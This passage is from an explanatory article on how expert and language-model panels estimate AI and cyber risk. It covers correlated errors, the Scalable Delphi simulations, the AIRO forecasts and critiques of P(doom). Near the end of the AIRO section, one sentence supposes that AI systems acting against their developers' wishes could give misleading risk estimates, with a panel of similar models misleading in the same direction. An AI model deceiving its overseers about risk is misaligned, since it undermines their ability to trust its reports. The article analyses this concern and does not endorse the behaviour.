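If the errors were independent, *r* would be 0 and the variance would be *s*²/*n*. A panel with correlated errors is therefore only as accurate as a smaller panel of independent experts, whose size is

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

A panel's effective size is the number of independent experts who would provide the same amount of information. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out this equivalence in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described the upper limits as remarkably low. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, adding experts moves the effective size towards 1/*r* but never past it.

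| Correlation between errors | Nine experts are worth | 272 experts are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 272 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

SaferAI's ransomware panel had nine members and the MIT-led Delphi study had 272. If the correlation between experts' errors were 0.5 in both, the larger panel would be worth only a fifth of an independent expert more. Nobody knows the actual correlation in either panel, because the true values of the quantities they estimated are still unknown. The formula also assumes that every pair of experts is equally correlated. This is never exactly right, though *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the formula closely fitted panels of language models.

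The loss can be greater when a panel's job is to catch mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives an example with two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. If two reviewers each miss a danger that often and their errors are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If they always miss the same dangers, the second reviewer catches nothing new and the rate stays at 20%.

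### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

An error that every expert shares doesn't make their answers differ. The expected variance of the answers around the panel's mean is only *s*²(1 − *r*), so for a given error size *s*, a panel with a higher correlation *r* seems to agree more.

An analyst who calculates a confidence interval from that spread will make it too narrow to serve as a range for the true value, by a factor of

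√((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/(1 − *r*)).

For nine experts with a correlation of 0.5, this is about 3.2. In the Delphi study, the interval for dangerous capabilities extends about 5 percentage points either side of 21.5%. If 120 people answered and their errors had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would have to extend about 26 points either side. Saeri and colleagues caution that their averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

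A bias that is the same on every question is even harder to notice. If the estimates of the 25 imaginary security specialists from the earlier break-in example were 7 points too high on every question, their errors might show no correlation, because correlation measures how errors vary around their average. The formula would then treat them as 25 independent experts, although adding more specialists like them would not remove the 7-point bias.

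*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) found that individual estimates in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters do not scatter evenly around the truth. Such even scatter is a common explanation for the accuracy of crowds.

### Correlations in real panels

Experts' forecasts are often very similar. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Other studies it cites found correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

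But correlated forecasts don't necessarily mean correlated errors. As Cooke points out, every forecast of a volcanic eruption's volume will be large and every forecast of a lava dome's weekly growth will be small, because the experts are estimating the same things. The effective panel size depends on whether the experts miss in the same direction.

Cooke measured the correlation between experts in 40 panels with known answers by recording where each true value fell in each expert's distribution. The average was 0.39. Taken at face value, that makes 12 experts equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and a panel of any size equivalent to at most about 2.6. This would help explain the advice in Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, that a panel gains very little from going beyond 12 members.

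In the classical model, which Cooke's panels used, experts don't see one another's answers. Group discussion is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the 0.39. Shared background and evidence are more plausible causes.

Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used a cruder measure on 28 earlier panels from Delft, recording only whether each expert's median was above or below the true value. In a panel of eight experts on how pollution spreads through the air, the average correlation was about 0.55. All eight erred in the same direction on 10 of the 23 questions. Independent experts with the same individual tendencies would be expected to do that on fewer than one question. Among five property investment managers, the correlation was 0.32. By the formula, the five managers were equivalent to 2.2 independent experts, and the eight pollution experts to 1.6.

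Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of the panels. They thought this might be weaker evidence of dependence than many people would expect. The number of seed questions probably explains much of this result. None of the 12 panels with 13 or fewer seeds showed significant dependence, but 12 of the 14 with more seeds did. (The other two panels had no result.) Finding no significant correlation in a new AI panel with ten seeds is therefore very little evidence that its members are independent.

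*An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) analysed all the studies in the Delft database and found that correlations between experts were more common than correlations among one expert's own answers. Where experts were correlated, methods that accounted for this produced better forecasts.

Crowds of forecasters may be more independent than panels of specialists. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites earlier research that puts the typical correlation between forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, Beaumaster and Schrater found that people who had taken the same training shared no extra errors, while people on the same team shared a few. Pairs of teammates were wrong together about 1.15 times as often as expected, and groups of three about 1.21 times. The training was a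 short course in probability, though, so the result is weak evidence about people who have spent ten years in the same profession.

### When shared information helps

Experts who share information can be less independent and more accurate at the same time. Suppose nine experts each have a typical error of 10 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The organisers then give them all a report on criminal groups, which cuts each expert's typical error to 4 points. Most of the remaining error comes from flaws in the report, so the correlation rises to 0.8. The effective panel size falls from 3.5 to 1.2, but the panel's typical error also falls, from 5.4 points to 3.6.

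Organisers shouldn't withhold good evidence just to keep panellists independent, but they should count a report that nine panellists have read as one piece of evidence, not nine. If the report overstates the number of criminal groups threefold, every estimate that relies on it will be too high.

### Why AI panellists might be wrong together

Panellists on AI questions draw on the same small body of public evidence. Broomell and Budescu's model of expert judgement shows how this can correlate their estimates even if they use different parts of it. In the model, each expert combines several cues and adds some random error. If two experts each rely on a different cue and make no random errors, their estimates are exactly as correlated as the cues. One security expert might rely on Cybench and another on BountyBench, but a better language model usually scores higher on both, so both experts will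 raise their estimates. Both will be wrong if these hacking exercises are a poor guide to real attacks.

The people also overlap. Cooke notes that scientists on a panel tend to have similar training, follow the same literature and know one another. This is probably truer of AI risk than of most fields. For example, Malcolm Murray, who led SaferAI's elicitation studies, is also a contributing author on the MIT-led Delphi study, and many of its contributing authors were panellists. Two AI panels that reach similar answers may therefore be less independent than they appear.

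A survey's average also depends on who agrees to take part. Suppose half of all specialists put some risk at 2% and the other half put it at 10%, so their average is 6%. If the survey attracts people who are worried about AI, and those who say 10% are three times as likely to answer, its average will be 8%. If it instead attracts people who are enthusiastic about AI, and those who say 2% are three times as likely to answer, its average will be 4%. Sending out more invitations would not correct either error, because one group would still be more likely to answer than the other.

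Incentives could also push estimates in either direction. People at AI companies may prefer to believe that their models are both powerful and safe. People at safety organisations and security companies depend on others taking the danger seriously, while an academic known for dismissing AI hype may be slow to concede that a model is dangerous. *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts* (Hartley and French, 2021) also lists the fear of being an outlier and worry about being held to account later. An expert who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a disaster will give higher estimates, and one who dreads looking foolish may give lower ones. Nobody has measured how large these effects are on AI panels. Anonymous answers reduce social pressure but don't change what people have come to believe.

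Sceptics can share assumptions just as worried experts can. Superforecasters tend to start from past frequencies and expect little change, which works well on most questions. On AI benchmarks, this habit would have made them all underestimate progress, and their estimate of a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad fits that explanation. Worried specialists may all assume that a new capability will quickly lead to harm. If so, they will overestimate harm whenever criminals lack the money, skill or patience to use what a model can do.

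Feedback between rounds makes panellists' estimates more correlated when they move towards the majority. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment in which people who saw others' predictions gave more similar answers, and notes that this can make the crowd less accurate.

Chatbots may be a newer source of shared bias. If half of a panel asks the same language model for background, its mistakes could end up in half of the answers. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards what language models predict, but no more than would be expected if forecasters were moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it covered unusually skilled forecasters in the first months of ChatGPT. Organisers could at least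 ask panellists whether they used a chatbot, and which one.

### Choosing people and keeping them apart

Organisers can raise the effective panel size by recruiting people who know different things. Broomell and Budescu recount a 1978 result by Hogarth that adding experts who lower the panel's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate individuals. Suppose eight security researchers make errors that have a correlation of 0.5. A ninth researcher of the same kind would cut the panel's typical error by less than 1%. An insurance analyst whose errors are one and a half times as large, but unrelated to the researchers' errors, would cut it by 8%.

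It's hard to know in advance which panellists' errors will be unrelated. Hanea and colleagues recommend recruiting for diversity in knowledge, age, experience and gender, but describe these as stand-ins for differences in how people think, and say that nobody knows how much diversity is enough. The evidence from Cooke's 40 panels is mixed. Where experts disagreed more about whether a value would be high or low, they were better calibrated on average, but the average of their medians was further from the truth. For a panel on AI-assisted crime, recruiting people with different evidence, such as an insurer's claims records or a police investigator's case files, seems more useful than recruiting people with different job titles.

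Adding generalist forecasters to a panel of specialists corrects only some shared errors. Generalists were more accurate than specialists about the laboratory trial of language models, perhaps because they were less attached to the field's expectations. But in the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters both gave less than a 50% chance to each of the four AI results that occurred, so a panel combining the two groups would still have given estimates that were too low.

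Another option is to divide the panel into groups that don't see each other's answers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose any two of 12 experts start with a correlation of 0.2, and discussing the question together raises it to 0.5. If all 12 talk in one group, the panel is equivalent to 1.8 independent experts. If they talk in three groups of four, it is equivalent to 2.9. Members can still correct each other's misreadings, but a persuasive bad argument can reach only three other people. Hanea and colleagues list how much interaction creates too much dependence as an open research question.

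In SaferAI's pilot, Murray and colleagues put people from the same organisation in different groups. This gave each group a wider mix of views, but it also made the two groups more alike. Organisers who want to use one group as a check on another should put people from the same organisation in the same group.

### Reporting groups separately

Publishing each group's answer lets readers see disagreements that an overall average hides. The gap between the answers also sets a minimum error for at least one group. The final averages of the pilot's two groups were 25 points apart, so at least one of them must be 12.5 points or more from the true rate. If two groups agree, they may still share the same bias.

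If organisers want a single number, they can weight groups instead of people. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows that when experts fall into clusters that are independent of each other, the best estimate is a weighted average of the clusters' averages. For example, a panel might have eight AI researchers and two police investigators, with a correlation of 0.6 within each profession and none between them. The panel is worth 2.2 independent experts if each person gets equal weight, and 2.8 if each profession does. The best weights, 55% for the researchers and 45% for the police, are hardly any better than weighting the professions equally.

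Real clusters of experts are rarely so clear. Hartley and French warn that even the experts may not know what they have in common, and therefore group them by how similar their answers to the seed questions are. This grouping makes sense only if the seed questions come from the same field as the questions of interest.

### Allowing for an error that everyone shares

If every available expert shares an error, organisers can't remove it by changing whom they recruit or how they weight the answers, but they can widen the final interval to allow for it.

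Suppose a panel's central estimate is 40 AI-assisted break-ins a year in some industry, with a pooled 90% interval of 20 to 80, or a factor of two either way. The analyst thinks the whole field could also be wrong by a factor of three, at the same level of confidence. If the two kinds of error are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, their variances add, so the combined interval extends on that scale by

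√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)²) = 1.30.

Converting back gives *e*^1.30, or a factor of about 3.7, so the interval now runs from 11 to 147 break-ins. Recruiting more experts of the same kind can shrink only the factor of two. Even if that factor disappeared, the interval would run from 13 to 120.

Choosing the factor of three is the difficult part. The best evidence is how far earlier panels' central estimates were from the truth on similar questions, since averaging should already have removed much of the individual error from them. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' forecasts were wrong by a factor of about two for the cost of hydrogen and by a factor of 60 for carbon dioxide captured from the air. With so large a range, the term for common error is itself a judgement, and it greatly affects the result. A factor of ten instead of three would give an interval of 4 to 443. Winkler (1981), in *Combining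 Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, likewise found that the combined distribution depends quite heavily on how much dependence the analyst assumes. The analyst should also check whether the experts' own intervals already allow for the field being wrong, to avoid counting the same doubt twice.

There is some evidence that adjustments of this kind help. Hartley and French used the Delft data to test a method that groups similar experts and corrects for the errors and overconfidence they showed on the seed questions. Compared with the classical model, it gave similar medians and wider intervals, which were better calibrated but less informative. Hartley and French tested the grouping and the corrections together, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from allowing for dependence.

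Some analysts object to adjusting experts' answers at all, because the result is no longer the experts' own and the experts can't be held accountable for it. Organisers can meet much of this objection by publishing the panel's original interval next to the widened one and stating the factor they used. A reader who thinks a factor of three is too small can then redo the calculation with ten.

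## Can language models serve as the panel?

Several research groups now use language models in place of human experts. A model can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, and there is no risk of panelists dropping out. But copies of one model share all of their training, so their answers may be much less independent than those of human experts.

The most detailed test of the idea is Scalable Delphi, a method from Lorenz and Fritz. They instruct one language model to answer as five people. For questions about cyberattacks, these personas are a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona receives the same evidence and separately gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. A mediator, also a language model, then summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower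 values, without attributing them to specific personas. The personas revise their answers, and the organisers take the mean or median of the revised estimates.

A three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three or four months. Using language models as the panel, Lorenz and Fritz reran SaferAI's ransomware study, which required 50 estimates from each expert, in about 11 minutes. The rerun cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

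### Predicting benchmark scores

Nobody can observe how often criminals with a given AI model would succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on benchmark scores. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, showed the personas the other agents' scores and descriptions, and asked for the missing score in a single round of estimates. Across three benchmarks, the two models' predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, with an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other agents' average score would have given errors of 12 to 20 points.

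The panels weren't simply recalling the published Cybench scores. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to state those scores from memory, the errors were about three to four times as large as the panels' errors.

They also repeated the tests with the names of the agents and benchmarks hidden.

| Benchmark | Correlation with names shown | Correlation with names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench (within each type of task) | 0.71 | 0.30 |
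| Cybench | 0.97 | −0.22 |
| CyberGym | 0.92 | −0.40 |

The negative correlations are less bad than they look, because reasonable guesses can produce them. Someone who knows nothing about the hidden agent might guess the average of the visible scores. That average is lower when the hidden agent's score is higher, so this strategy produces a correlation of exactly −1.

With the names visible, the personas could estimate the hidden agent's score by comparing it with weaker and stronger agents. One persona reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 60%, but stronger than o3-mini, which had scored 22.5%, and settled on about 30%. This is useful, but it requires scores from similar systems, which amount to a reference class. A panel estimating how many criminal groups a new model will attract has no such reference class. On CyberGym, calibration was worst where the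 hidden agent had outscored every agent the panel could see.

The ranges were less reliable than the estimates. They contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so an analyst who put them into a risk model as 90% intervals would understate the uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals.

### Five personas, one model

On the ransomware questions, first answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points between two models using the same persona. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

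An analyst who used only one model would therefore see five apparent specialists agree to within about half a point, but switching to another company's model would change the answers by almost nine times as much. The summary narrows the gap between personas because they see one another's answers and move towards the average. It can't do much about the gap between models because each panel sees only its own model's answers.

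Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread of first answers and the disagreement between models are better signs of uncertainty than the spread of final answers. But disagreement between models doesn't reveal errors that both models share.

Writing more varied personas probably wouldn't help much. Lorenz and Fritz also reran SaferAI's pilot study, once with the five security specialists and once with five identical "superforecasters". Switching personas changed the panel's estimates by an average of 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points with Opus 4.1, whereas the pilot's two human groups differed by an average of 16.6 points.

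### A misreading that most of the panel shared

One of the ransomware questions shows how a simulated panel can converge on the wrong answer. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay hand over an average of $550,000. The question was about the size of the ransom. The organisers meant the amount that paying victims hand over, and the human experts understood it that way. The simulated panels used models from two different companies, and in each panel four of the five personas instead multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000, the average across all victims.

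The one Opus 4.1 persona that had read the question as intended began at $575,000. After the mediator noted in its summary that one expert's estimate was much higher than the rest, this persona cut its estimate to $275,000, citing its position as an outlier. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its estimate and suggested that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

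Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning traces, which the models write before answering. The Opus 4.1 personas' official explanations didn't mention the multiplication. When the researchers reworded the question and ran it again, every persona's estimate for the least capable AI system was within 6% of $550,000.

That repair would have been hard with people, because experts remember their earlier answers and the reports they have read. With a model, organisers can start afresh, remove one piece of evidence and see how far the estimate moves. They can also add evidence to an old study. Lorenz and Fritz reran a 2019 elicitation on melting ice sheets with GPT-5.1 and gave it observations from after 2018. Its median estimates of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise fell by 11 to 28%. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of this change is right, but an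 analyst can see how the new observations changed the answer.

Organisers could also use models to test the wording of a questionnaire before sending it to human experts. If the personas split between $165,000 and $550,000, the question needs rewriting, whichever answer is correct.

### Estimates of how many criminals will attack

The models differed most on the quantities that human experts also find hardest. The table gives the final medians for an AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks in the study. The last column is the product of the other two.

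| Panel | Criminal groups | Attempts per group per year | Total attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The choice of model changes the total almost nineteenfold. Both models listed the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, about equally often but assigned them very different numbers, so the written reasons don't explain the gap.

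SaferAI had already used simulated experts for the same ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas and collected only one round of estimates, because early trials suggested that another round made little difference. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying two estimates that are each 70% lower gives a result 91% lower, which could explain why the simulated experts' estimate of the total increase in harm was sometimes less than a tenth of the human one.

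Sonnet 4.5 therefore gave lower numbers than the human experts in a scenario where Opus 4.1, from the same company, gave much higher ones. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference. An analyst can't apply the same correction to all language models' estimates, because whether a model guesses low or high on such questions seems to depend on the model and the prompt.

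The simulated experts also varied less than the human ones. The human panel's distribution of total harm developed a longer upper tail as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen criminals use such systems. The simulated panel's distribution showed no such pattern. The simulated panel was also inconsistent, sometimes estimating less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt stated that this AI could solve all the easier tasks too.

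Narrow ranges can distort a risk model even when the best guesses are sensible. In the earlier example, the most likely baseline is 20 attacks a year, but a long upper tail raises the mean to 30. If a simulated expert keeps 20 as the most likely value but gives a range of 10 to 30, the mean falls to 20. AI would then appear to reduce harm by a third, even though the expert thought it would change nothing. In two of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios, current AI appeared to lower the expected damage, and they suspect that this effect contributed to the odd result. The simulated experts had also argued that unreliable AI tools could hinder skilled attackers.

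Only the ransomware scenario had human estimates to compare with. For the other eight, one cybersecurity expert checked the simulated values for implausible ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their totals may be systematically too low.

### When the model agrees with the experts

The close match on probabilities is strong evidence that both panels are right only if the model would have been unlikely to agree with the experts had they been wrong.

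A language model's agreement with the experts is weaker evidence than an independent analyst's, because the model has learned from the threat reports, news stories and blog posts that the experts read and in some cases wrote. Suppose an independent analyst would come close to the experts' estimate 80% of the time if the estimate is right and 10% of the time if it is badly wrong. The analyst's agreement then favours the estimate by 8 to 1. A language model might come close 80% of the time if the estimate is right and 60% of the time if it is badly wrong, so its agreement would favour the estimate by only about 1.3 to 1.

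Lorenz and Fritz chose cybersecurity studies published after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have copied the answers, but this doesn't remove the shared background. The models also don't just repeat what experts have published. The ice-sheet study was old enough to be in their training data, yet both models estimated about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise for 2050 under high warming, roughly half the human median of 120.

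Spiro found more direct signs that models inherit human biases. On questions that closed before ChatGPT existed, Metaculus forecasters overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 percentage points for technology and by much less for economics. Language models later showed a similar pattern, with the same 25-point error on technology. Human and model biases had a correlation of 0.87 across five topics, which are too few to establish much.

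### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

Using models from several companies may add little independent opinion, because the models tend to make similar errors. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions with known outcomes. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula for effective panel size, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1.3.

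Unforeseeable events add to the correlation caused by shared training, because they make all forecasters miss in the same direction. But the Metaculus community's average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the models, so people did foresee some of what the models missed. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they had to answer with just a number, without looking anything up or explaining their reasoning. They are also much weaker than the models of late 2026.

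Newer models may be no more independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the figures would have been 33% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance predicts. Accurate models shared more of their errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An organiser who picks the best models for a panel will therefore tend to pick models that make the same mistakes.

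Asking one model to check another's answers has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a regularly updated set of forecasts by language models. AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of general AI capability, with no more than one from each model family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. AIRO publishes the median of their answers.

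The main question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a similar question a few months earlier.

| Period | AIRO models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models also gave an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2050, compared with the experts' 4.2%. Subtracting the estimates for AI-caused catastrophes leaves 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts. Subtracting medians is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the models differ from the experts mainly on the risk from AI.

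The median of 6% for 2050 hides a wide range of forecasts, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the middle two forecasts must add up to 12%. Since neither can be above 7.5%, both must be at least 4.5%. Fable 5.1 therefore gave at least three times the probability that Opus 5 did, although Anthropic made both. If the institute's selection rule had left out Opus 5, the published figure could have been noticeably higher.

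AIRO also forecasts smaller harms. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that people can observe these losses, which might tell us something about the larger risks. Checking the forecasts against them would at least start to give the models a track record on harm.

### Accuracy against superforecasters

The institute's case for trusting AIRO rests partly on models' accuracy on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark of forecasting questions. This result doesn't rule out equal accuracy, but it doesn't demonstrate it either. The leading system came from Cassi AI.

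The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for the benchmark in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving systems with a human score that isn't being updated. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

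Dominus (2026) found another weakness in the benchmark, which is that forecasters see the current market price for the questions that come from prediction markets. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and after a correction for the number of tests, none had beaten that price. A system could therefore rank near the top by copying the market price.

A live competition avoids the problem of the old human scores. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September. One season's results partly reflect luck, but together with the benchmark they are good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast ordinary news events about as well as the best people.

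These systems differ from AIRO's panel. Many combine several models with specialised search tools, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. AIRO also selects its models by general capability instead of forecasting record.

The questions differ even more. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes the machines' main advantage to their speed, which lets them use historical base rates for almost every part of a forecast. An unprecedented AI disaster has no historical base rate.

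Risk models also depend on conditional questions, such as how often an attack would succeed if criminals had a certain AI system. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute's researchers expect gradual improvement but still think models are worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. This weakness also affects part of AIRO. Its models' estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 under the assumption of faster progress in AI capability over the next six months, but it is unclear how far to trust such an adjustment.

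The institute is testing models' conditional forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to measure a conditional rate that they could never get from historical data. A model that fails to forecast these rates would be hard to trust on cyberattacks, although success in a game with fixed rules wouldn't show that it understands criminals.

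### Models forecasting AI

AI forecasters have had unusual difficulty predicting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, a forecast that Astral Codex Ten lists among their failures. Events with a 5% chance do happen, but both kinds of forecaster have underestimated AI progress year after year. If models learned this bias from people, adding them to a human panel won't correct it.

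Organisers can't easily remove the habit with a prompt. Researchers at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that when they ask a model to adopt the views of people who expect very rapid progress, it gives higher numbers on every AI question without working out what those views imply.

Developers' training could also influence the answers. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to respond in ways that people rate as helpful. Spiro suggests that this stage may push different companies' models towards similar habits of judgement. Developers also have a stake in the answers about AI risk. A company might train its models to sound reassuring about its products, or to take the dangers as seriously as its public statements do, and either could change the models' forecasts without the company intending it.

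In AIRO's first results, the models gave higher risk estimates than the human experts, so training to reassure people doesn't seem to explain their answers. But the results don't show how the same models would have answered without that training. Researchers with access to versions of a model from before and after each stage of training could test this by asking each version the same questions. AIRO could also add models from other developers, including some in China, whose training and commercial interests differ from OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

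AIRO also tracks the risk that AI systems will act against their developers' wishes. A model whose training had made it prone to this might also give a misleading answer about the risk, and a panel of similar models could all mislead in the same direction.

Future models will probably also learn from AIRO's published forecasts. If a model released in 2028 puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 6%, it may have estimated that number independently or repeated it from AIRO's dashboard.

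## Should decisions rest on these numbers?

Governments and companies can act on a panel's estimate long before anyone can check it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't act on such estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. They first made the argument in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they reposted in October 2026 because they consider the newer estimates no more rigorous.

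They first argue that stating a probability does not make it credible. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence. But most probabilities people encounter, such as those used to set insurance premiums, come from a tested method, so people tend to trust a number more than a verbal judgement, even when the number is a guess.

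Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a policymaker who wants to restrict the open release of AI models should explain why to the people and companies who benefit from open models, and citing a panel's 10% estimate doesn't explain it.

A forecaster could justify a probability of extinction by AI from past cases, as car insurers do for accidents. Switching to another set of accident records might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have proposed extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster could instead calculate the probability from a theory, which is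 partly how astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of AI and society. The remaining option is personal judgement, but no forecaster has a track record of predicting extinctions.

The critics' objection is limited in scope. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and considers it extremely valuable, and both critics accept that forecasts of existential risk may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their argument is also much weaker against estimates of ransomware losses, which start from crime records.

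Harford also warns that an accurate forecast can answer the wrong question. A maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. It wouldn't have known what to build even if its forecast had been perfect. Similarly, a government that knew the exact chance of an AI catastrophe would still need to know which kind to prepare for.

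### Confidence triplets

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes to keep asking experts but to record their ignorance separately. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides you haven't seen, a single probability of rolling a star mixes the randomness of the roll with your ignorance of the unseen sides.

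A confidence triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*], has three parts that add up to 1. *C* is how certain the evidence makes you that the event will happen, *N* is how certain it makes you that it won't, and *I* is the remainder, ignorance. For a star on the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Lohn calls *C* the Belief in the event, here 17%. The event's Plausibility is 1 − *N*, or 67%, because all three hidden sides could have stars. The probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*), which ignores the hidden sides and gives 33%. An analyst can get all three numbers by asking an expert how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against.

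The table applies this to three of Lohn's triplets for an AI catastrophe. The last column uses another standard conversion, which splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes.

| Triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, *C*/(*C* + *N*) | Probability, ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
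| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 50% |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |

If two experts both say "25%", one could hold the second triplet and the other the third. One thinks the evidence is complete and mostly reassuring, while the other has seen almost no evidence either way. Lohn also shows that a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know.

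The last column shows a weakness, though. Changing the conversion raises the sceptic's probability in the bottom row from 0.1% to 25%. A triplet shows how much an expert doesn't know, but anyone comparing a probability with a threshold must still decide how to treat that ignorance.

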